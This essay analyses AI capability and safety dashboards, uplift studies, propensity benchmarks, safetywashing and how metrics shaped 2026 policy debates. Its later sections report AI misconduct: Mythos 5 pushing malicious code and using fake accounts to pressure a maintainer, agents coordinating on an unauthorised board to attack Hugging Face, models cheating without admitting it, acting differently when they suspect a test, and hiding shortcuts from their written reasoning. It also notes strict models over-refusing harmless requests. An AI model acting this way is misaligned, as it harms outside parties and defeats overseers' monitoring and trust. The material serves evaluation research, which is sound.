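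Companies ask the narrower question of whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. The best overview is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's (2026) *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. According to a passage of the report reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2026), several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

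"Could not rule out" is a much weaker finding than "showed". It could describe a model that would greatly help a novice, one that would help little, or one that the company hadn't tested well enough. Adding safeguards is sensible in all three cases, but the announcement doesn't let outsiders tell them apart or see how quickly the danger is growing. A finding that a model is below the threshold isn't conclusive either. The report also warns that models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

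### What people achieve with a model's help

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people. Researchers give some participants access to the model and others only the usual resources, such as the internet, and set everyone the same task. In its simplest form:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology laboratory procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who used only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the models almost certainly helped.

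That figure is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that people were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. The size of the gain therefore depends on how people did without the model. If 5% of the internet group succeeded, the same odds ratio would imply about 20% with the model, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If 50% succeeded, it would imply about 82%, an uplift of 32 points.

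The results of an uplift study can differ from those of a question-and-answer test for several reasons. In a test, the model gets a clear question written by an expert, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. A novice may also understand the advice but lack the manual skill to follow it. A model that answers every question correctly provides no uplift if the answers are easy to find online. Conversely, a model with a mediocre score may help a great deal if it is good at the one step where people usually get stuck.

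AISI's finding that models beat experts by 60% on biology questions doesn't show how much they help anyone. The 4.7 figure is more relevant, but it measures written instructions, not laboratory work. AISI scored the instructions on a ten-point scale and tested a selection in a laboratory to check that the scores were realistic. In its internal studies, novices also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is weak evidence of uplift, because the most determined participants may have both used the model more and worked harder.

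Uplift studies have drawbacks as a basis for a dashboard. They take far longer than automated tests, so the model may be out of date before the results appear. Researchers can't ethically ask people to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks, which may be easier or harder than the real one. As search engines build in AI, comparison participants who have only the internet also do better, so measured uplift could shrink even if malicious people have become more capable overall.

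### Whether a general index already gives warning

One objection is that these special tests are unnecessary because dangerous abilities rise with general ones. Hacking requires programming, planning and persistence, which also raise scores on general tests. Shevlane and colleagues themselves expected results on dangerous capabilities to correlate often with overall ability. The trends support this, since AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's results on software. A government that had watched only a general index since 2023 would have had good reason to expect AI to become much better at hacking by 2026.

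Giving warning at the right time is a harder test for the index. According to Epoch AI, the best general ECI score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. On Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Seven months of general progress is about eight ECI points, so an alarm set at a particular general score could have gone off too late without a margin of about that size. The margin needed would be smaller if Mythos Preview was also ahead of the trend in general ability. *Claude Mythos #3*, on the blog thezvi, argues that it wasn't, after allowing for the model's size and the time since earlier releases, but that its cyber abilities had still crossed a frightening threshold.

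An early version of Mythos Preview had a cyber score but no general score, because Epoch AI had too few results to calculate one. The general index therefore could not provide any warning about that version. Several older cyber tests were also of limited use because they were close to saturated. GPT-5.5 looked about as good as the released version of Mythos Preview until newer tests showed a difference between them.

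General scores can also overstate the danger. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the general ECI in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber in October at six to seven months. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, and The Decoder suggests that it may have done so badly at developing exploits because it was distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model.

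Different dangerous abilities arrive at different times. In AISI's tests, models overtook experts on biology questions in early 2024 but did not complete any expert-level cyber task until 2025. A general score is also no guide to safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how well they resisted attempts to make them comply with harmful requests, and found a negligible relationship (R² = 0.097).

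The general index can still help show when to test. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark, including the cyber ones. A model whose expected score approaches a worrying level is an obvious candidate for a direct test. The expected score can't replace that test, because a model like Mythos Preview may do much better than expected and one like Kimi K3 much worse.

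### Publication and secrecy

Some gaps in the dashboards are deliberate. Shevlane and colleagues warned that published results could encourage governments to invest in new weapons, that others could train models on the test questions, and that the methods testers use to draw out a dangerous ability would also work for criminals. A developer that learned from the results that it was falling behind might even cut its safety testing to catch up.

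Technical detail that people publish for good reasons can help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A detailed account of how a model solved a biological task could be at least as useful to an attacker.

Secrecy also forces legislators and researchers to rely on companies' own accounts of their models, and they can easily mistake a blank in a dashboard for an absence of danger. Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies. It then began publishing trends because it believed the public needed evidence to cope with rapid changes in AI.

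The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because publishing a score reveals far less than publishing a task. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and publishes aggregated results over time, without aiming to compare particular models. CAISI went further with Kimi K3, naming the model and publishing its cyber scores before the planned release of its weights. Naming models is riskier in biology, since it would tell a would-be attacker which one to use, and the risk is greatest for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. Shevlane and colleagues suggested a compromise for sharing results between developers: report only that a model has passed a threshold, set the thresholds high, and wait until release to give more detail. This protects sensitive information, but thresholds high enough to do so will also give little warning of dangerous capabilities.

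Some omissions have no safety benefit. AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed its harder simulated attack in three of ten attempts, but not how many steps it completed on average. Epoch needed that average for its index, so it had to leave the result out.

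## What systems tend to do, and whether safeguards hold

A propensity is what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. Suppose two AI sales assistants each fool the customer nine times in ten when researchers tell them to deceive. Under normal instructions, the first lies in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the second in 1 of every 10. A test of the ability to deceive would give them the same score, even though the second lies in a hundred times as many conversations.

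Real models can differ this much. In July 2026, AISI found that models in its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations unconnected with the tests. Forkast reports that ten of 122 runs, across seven models, included unsanctioned actions. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), from Anthropic, attributes nine of those ten to Claude Mythos 5. That is 21% of the model's 43 runs, compared with one of the 79 runs by the other six models. The comparison is rough, because a model that is worse at hacking may avoid unsanctioned actions only by getting stuck early.

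### Too little and too much

A model's predicted score in the ECI's equation rises whenever its capability rises, whatever the benchmark. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this can't work for propensities, because too much of one can be as bad as too little. They give each question a band of suitable values, from l to u, and multiply two S-shaped curves:

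P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

θ is the model's propensity. The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one. The slope a sets how sharp both changes are (it is steeper for narrow bands), and A scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the band. If there is no upper limit, the second curve is always 1 and the formula turns into the ordinary one for capability, in which more is always better.

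One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. On a scale of risk aversion from about −3 to +3, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With a base slope of 1, a model at −1 always chooses correctly, one at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and one at 3 only about 4% of the time. The same extra caution would help on a question where the safe option was best, so a leaderboard that ranked models by caution would not show which ones choose well.

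The researchers tested twelve models for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would mostly reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. They also gave the models standing instructions that pushed them towards one extreme or the other in seven steps. The measured propensity usually followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. A published figure for a propensity therefore means little without the instructions the model was given.

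Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then checked whether propensities help predict which questions a model gets right, once the 18 ADeLe abilities are taken into account. On benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen, adding propensities raised its accuracy by only 0.019 on the scale used for ADeLe, where guessing scores 0.5. On familiar benchmarks the gain was negligible. Existing dashboards therefore lose very little by leaving out these propensities when the aim is to predict test scores. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but they haven't tested that, and none of the four propensities they studied resembles deceit or sabotage. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits.

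### One safety score or several

Item response methods can also test whether safety is a single quality. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* looks for common factors behind 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were practically uncorrelated (0.01).

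Strict models also tended to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests each correlated at about −0.7 with scores on a test of answering harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise one safety score while lowering another. A model can be too strict as well as too lenient, and a nurse who asks about overdoses may be worse off with the "safer" one.

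*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits a single "latent safety ability" for each benchmark separately, so the two studies don't conflict. The problem arises when someone averages across benchmarks.

How well safeguards hold depends on who is attacking them. Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a standard set of safety tests, so the scores barely distinguish them. On another benchmark, AILuminate, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. Persistence also helps attackers. A safeguard that stops 99% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

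### What developers report

Almost all the leading developers publish results on the same few capability tests. The AI Index 2026 lists seven well-known models against nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results for capability but only five of 63 for responsibility, and three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5. The responsibility benchmarks also include Cybench and WMDP, which test hazardous skills and knowledge, so coverage of what models tend to do is even more limited.

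Stanford HAI points out that developers test their models internally but seldom disclose results on benchmarks that outsiders can use to compare them, so the empty cells don't mean that nobody ran any tests. A company's own test may well be better than BBQ, a bias benchmark from 2021, but it can't show how a rival's model compares.

Independent dashboards make up for some of this. The Artificial Analysis index gives credit for not inventing answers, and Arena has its Alignment Index. Both measure behaviour, which can differ sharply from capability. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis test, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had a rate of 89%. But that credit makes up only 5% of the index. If the component score were 100 minus the hallucination rate, going from the worst rate in that comparison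 (94%) to the best (22%) would add 3.6 points to the total.

Disclosure has generally got worse since 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100, rose from an average of 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. With only thirteen developers, the average depends a good deal on which ones are included, and without IBM it would be about 36.

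The transparency index gives companies credit for disclosing their conduct, even if that conduct is bad. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, Google earns a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out. A company with a badly behaved model could in principle score 100 if it was open about the model's behavior. The fall in scores still makes propensities harder to measure, because the gaps in disclosure include the effects models have after release.

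### Why 362 incidents is not a rate

The AI Incident Database's count of 362 incidents in 2025 was 55% higher than the year before, but a rate needs a denominator:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ number of uses

If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the rate per use fell by about 22%, but if use rose by only a quarter, the rate went up by about 24%. Nobody publishes the number of uses in a form that fits the database, so the count alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

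The numerator, the count of incidents, is uncertain too. Human editors review each submission to the database, and Stanford HAI warns that this favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages, found 435 in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts rise steeply, so the increase is unlikely to come only from how one database is edited, although more press interest in AI would raise both.

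Many incidents also reveal little about a model's tendencies. In one of the three that the AI Index describes, the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts after its developer loosened its filters. The other two are frauds in which criminals used AI to impersonate an actor and to copy a shop's website. Such frauds are counted as incidents even if the model did exactly what its user asked.

By contrast, the nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 do give a rate, about 21%. The sample is small, so even if the runs were independent, a 95% interval would range from about 11% to 35%. The rate also shouldn't be expected to hold in ordinary conversations, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

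### Safety benchmarks that tracked capability

Even when developers report safety scores, a rise may only mean that the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often this happens. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on twelve capability benchmarks, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then reversed some safety scales so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

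| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People's votes between answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
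| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked general capability at least as well as a typical capability test did. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

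"Safetywashing" suggests that tests of moral knowledge follow capability while tests of propensity don't, though it warns against relying on that distinction without measuring. It describes the MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy correlations as low, but the sycophancy figure of −66.8% is about as strong as Arena's 62.1%, in the opposite direction. Among these models, the more capable ones tended to flatter users more, so a capability index used as a proxy for honesty would have tended to rank the less honest models higher.

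The formula used to measure a quality can matter as much as which quality is measured. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

One fair objection to the study is that its models vary too much in size. They ranged from half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, and scores rise together across so wide a range. The same effect inflates the agreement between Epoch's benchmarks. Two equally capable models might still score differently on TruthfulQA, in which case the test would be measuring something other than capability. The models are also more than two years old, so the correlations may have changed.

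Another reply is that alignment matters even if it usually improves with capability, because in an unfamiliar situation a model might keep its skills but pursue the wrong aim. Ren and colleagues list this argument and answer that, if such cases persist as models improve, existing alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That seems right to the extent that a test of ordinary helpfulness can't show how a model would behave in situations the test doesn't include.

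Later work has tried to separate the two kinds of quality. One way is to include easy questions that nearly every model can answer, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' tests do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts a more general check to 56 benchmarks. A good test's results should correlate strongly with those of other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and weakly with those of tests of different qualities (discriminant validity). TruthfulQA fails on discriminant validity because its scores have an 81% correlation with capability.

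### Models that recognise a test

A test of propensity may not work if the model knows it is a test, because the model may behave differently when it thinks someone is watching. A capability test still works in that case, as long as the model tries. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

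The size of the problem depends on how much the suspicion changes behaviour:

measured rate = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate when not suspicious

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs, and misbehaves 1% of the time when suspicious and 20% of the time otherwise. The test would measure a misbehavior rate of 1.8%, but the rate in real use could be anything up to 20%, depending on how often the model is suspicious there. If the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it is suspicious, its suspicion doesn't distort the result. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is.

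So the share of suspicious runs matters less than the difference between the two rates, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic leaves this difference out. Anthropic did go beyond counting what the model wrote. Investigators examined the model's internal workings in transcripts from an automated audit and found signs in 43% of them that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But the system card gives little indication of which way awareness shifted those choices, or by how much.

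A model that believes it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in deployment, so no fixed correction to its test results will work. The usual fear is that it will behave better. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that a system capable of deception could appear benign under evaluation and act differently once deployed. But a model may also do things in a test that it would otherwise avoid, because it believes the people it is attacking are part of a simulation.

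Testers with access to a model's internal workings can suppress the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access, which they often lack. A less demanding check looks for odd patterns in the answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes an experiment in which researchers told models to be extra cautious, but only on certain kinds of question or after a trigger phrase. A statistic that flags improbable combinations, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, caught at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. A model that was more cautious on every question would leave no such pattern, and an auditor would need an earlier score to catch it. The models in the experiment were also following instructions, and a model acting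 on its own might be subtler.

### When training spoils the indicator

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This reasoning is some of the best evidence of what models tend to do, but training can ruin it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

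Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Someone who tracked only those words would have reported a large improvement. But solution features associated with shortcuts rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave them unmentioned.

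This was a small experimental run and not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over, but the mechanism probably does. Penalizing visible signs of a fault rewards hiding the signs as much as removing the fault, and a public dashboard that scored models on the honesty of their reasoning would give developers a reason to apply that kind of penalty.

Some models may also be able to shape their reasoning without any such accident. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because CoTControl, the benchmark for this ability, didn't exist yet. AISI similarly found in December that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

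### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR examined the claim in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. It put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

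By that reasoning, higher scores on capability dashboards can mean a weaker case for safety. If models are safe mainly because there are things they can't do, every rise in the ECI or the time horizon weakens that case a little, even if the models' behaviour stays the same.

METR also wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A dashboard based on the published documents would have made the monitoring look stronger.

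### The incidents of summer 2026

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes an ordinary exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The paper reports that no harm resulted.

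In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It would have scored well on an ethics questionnaire. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

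Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays, but it isn't clear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. A chart of attack rates would show the same fall either way.

In the other large incident of that summer, OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time would not have revealed that they would cooperate this way.

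Smaller breaches of the rules were common too. AISI treats its figures for cheating in its cyber tests as lower bounds, because its monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models rarely admit to cheating or mention it in their reasoning, so asking them is little help.

None of the main dashboards tracked whether agents stay within the limits of a task, what they do in large groups, or whether their explanations match their actions. They did track the skills involved. Cybench scores had been climbing for two years, and on those charts a model that gets better at breaking into computers counts as progress. Individual developers publish some rates of rule-breaking from their own tests, but each uses its own scenarios.

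Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count behaviour like this as important evidence of an alignment failure even though the model thought it was in a simulation, because its reasons for believing so were often invalid. On their advice, any future series would include such behaviour.

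## How the choice of metric has shaped policy arguments

Critics often argue that AI dashboards steer policy. In their account, a publisher picks a metric, people tell a story based on it, and officials act on the story. The choice of metric is easy to check, because publishers mostly explain their methods. To show that the choice shaped the story, a critic needs another reasonable metric that would have supported a different story. Showing that the story influenced officials is much harder, because it takes evidence that they would have decided otherwise without the figure, such as early drafts, minutes or testimony.

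A citation in an official document does not show that the statistic influenced the policy. A minister who has already decided to fund a data centre can ask an adviser for a supporting statistic, and the footnote will look the same as if the statistic had changed the minister's mind.

### Citations and reach

The clearest official use of a dashboard is in the government-commissioned International AI Safety Report, which relies on METR's time horizons. The metric therefore reached governments, though the citation doesn't prove that any of them changed a policy because of it.

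The AI Index has influenced policy arguments less directly. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes its lead researcher presenting the 2026 edition at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. One of the figures was that fewer than 25 Arena points separated the top four models, down from roughly 97 in the previous year's edition. Zweifel-Keegan suggests that if leading models are becoming indistinguishable, companies may start to compete on responsibility instead of raw computing power. This policy argument is based on a dashboard figure, but it comes from a commentator, not an official.

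AISI and CAISI also provide the British and American governments with their own measurements, so officials there can see test results without consulting a public leaderboard. This makes it even harder to attribute a policy decision to a dashboard.

### How 39 Arena points became 2.7%

Stanford HAI lists among the main findings of the AI Index 2026 that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The evidence is a pair of Arena scores, the ratings computed from visitors' votes. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report divides the difference by the lower score:

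(1,503 − 1,464) ÷ 1,464 = 2.7%

This percentage means very little because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary, like zero on a Celsius thermometer. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would be 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be 8.4%. The percentage also depends on which model's score is the divisor. The chapter gives the lead of closed-weight over open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, and both are correct for a 49-point gap.

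A win rate avoids the problem, since it depends only on the difference between the scores, d:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For 39 points, that is about 56%. Visitors would prefer the American model's answer in 56 contests out of 100, leaving ties aside.

A 56% win rate can describe very different situations. The American model might be slightly better at everything. Or the two models might be equally good on 88% of requests and split those votes evenly, while the American model wins every vote on the other 12% (44 + 12 = 56). Arena's text board is mostly everyday chat, where many requests are easy for both models, so a modest lead there could hide a large lead on harder work.

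"Effectively closed" is also an odd description of the trend, since the American lead grew from 5 points in February 2025, a win rate of about 51%, to 39 points in March 2026. That is more than the 26 points that separated first place from tenth on Arena in late November. The chapter is also inconsistent about February 2025. DeepSeek-R1 matches the top American model in one passage, surpasses it in another and trails it by five points in a third.

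The gap was indeed far bigger in 2023, and Stanford HAI warns in the same chapter that Arena rankings may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. There was good evidence that Chinese models had come close in everyday chat, but the published claim was not limited to everyday chat.

### Measuring the gap in months

Other analysts measure how long one group of models takes to reach a level that another has already reached. They mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only partly overlaps with comparing Chinese and American models. Amazon's Ergo, for example, is open-weight and American, and the top Chinese model in the AI Index's comparison must have been closed, because it outscored the best open-weight model by ten points.

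*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so a figure from release week favours open models. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

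The same analysis puts DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. A few weeks later, its Arena score was practically level with that of the best American model. The same model, at about the same time, can therefore support either "China has caught up" or "China is four months behind", depending on the metric.

Points and months don't convert neatly into each other. Epoch AI reports that open models lag by an average of four months on the ECI, which corresponds to a gap of 8 points. But Epoch has put the frontier's pace at between 14 and 16.6 points a year, so 8 points would take about six to seven months. Both figures can be right because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to pass a given score usually overshoots it, which adds to the gap in points but not to the lag in months.

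The measured lag of open models also depends on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open models may have tuned their models more to the public benchmarks, but with only eight private benchmarks, the difference could also reflect what the benchmarks cover. SemiAnalysis argues that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure the gap over time.

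In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag between open-weight models and the frontier at 6 to 7 months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months for two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

People who cite dashboards tend to drop these distinctions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) combines several dashboards to argue that open models have "caught up" on capability and price. It reports a three-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index, a five-point gap on the ECI and a lag of about 4.4 months on METR's time horizons. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and "caught up" is a generous description of that lag, since by the report's own calculation closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models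 are now just 4 months behind* then presented the finding as a gap between China and the United States. In November, the same site published Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, with a headline that put the possible lag at up to nine months.

### Computing capacity

The gap in hardware is far wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Comparing single sites doesn't establish the gap between countries, because a country can spread its chips over many smaller centres. But Somala and Bye (2026),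 in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, find a similar imbalance in chips, with Huawei set to produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as its American rival Nvidia.

A small gap in chat quality can coexist with a large gap in computing power. A company can train one good model with a modest share of the world's chips, particularly if the model learns from a stronger one's outputs. It needs many more chips to serve hundreds of millions of users or run thousands of experiments at once.

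| Measure | Result | Question it answers | Argument it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena score, best American and Chinese models | 39 points, or a 56% win rate (March) | Whose everyday answers do people prefer? | Companies will compete on cost or responsibility instead of raw ability |
| Lag of open models on a general index | About 3 months (December) | How soon can anyone download a similar model? | Governments should back open models |
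| Lag of open models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months (October) | How long do defenders have to prepare? | Restricting strong hacking models buys little time, or enough |
| One of China's largest data centres compared with the largest anywhere | About 7% (November) | How much computing can one site provide? | Export controls are holding Chinese companies back |

### One figure, opposite policies

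A narrow gap can support opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks China has caught up can argue that American export controls on chips have failed and should be lifted, or that they are too weak and should be tightened. The 7% figure is also ambiguous. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to the controls, which suggests that the controls work, but a critic could answer that they have given Huawei a reason to build a rival industry.

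The debate over restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview depended on how far open-weight models lagged behind the strongest models. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had closed the gap, so restricting the strongest models no longer mattered much. In the same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren reads their warning as an admission that nobody can now keep these abilities from malicious users. The agencies' advice fits that reading, but it would also be sensible if open-weight models were a year behind.

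Whether a restriction is moot depends less on the exact lag than on what defenders do with the time. Six months could be plenty to fix the flaws in a major browser but far too little for a hospital that rarely updates its equipment. Later evidence also weakened the claim that the gap had closed. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe stage of attack on ExploitBench in July, and Epoch still measured a six-month lag in October.

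According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. To attribute that decision to the four-month figure, one would have to rule out lobbying, the interests of American companies that use open models, and the difficulty of banning files people have already downloaded.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Training compute has directly influenced policy, because legislators have written compute thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26, with the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. An American executive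 order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Legislators chose compute largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 operations. That would put it above the European compute threshold and below the Californian one. Its developer would know this months before anyone could test the model and get a benchmark score.

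The main criticism of compute thresholds is that a fixed amount of compute produces more ability every year. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, a model that would once have needed 10^26 operations needs about 3.7 × 10^24 and falls below both thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The European Commission can change its threshold or add a model that falls below it, but this helps only if officials notice in time.

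Training compute is also a crude guide to danger. A small protein-design tool may deserve more scrutiny than a huge model that writes marketing copy, and the 2023 order set a separate threshold for biology in an attempt to address this. Training compute also doesn't show how much compute a user will let the model use when it runs, although using more can raise scores considerably.

These objections matter less if the threshold only decides which models are examined more closely. Testing a harmless model wastes some money, but failing to test a dangerous one because it was cheap to train is worse, and this becomes more likely as training costs fall.

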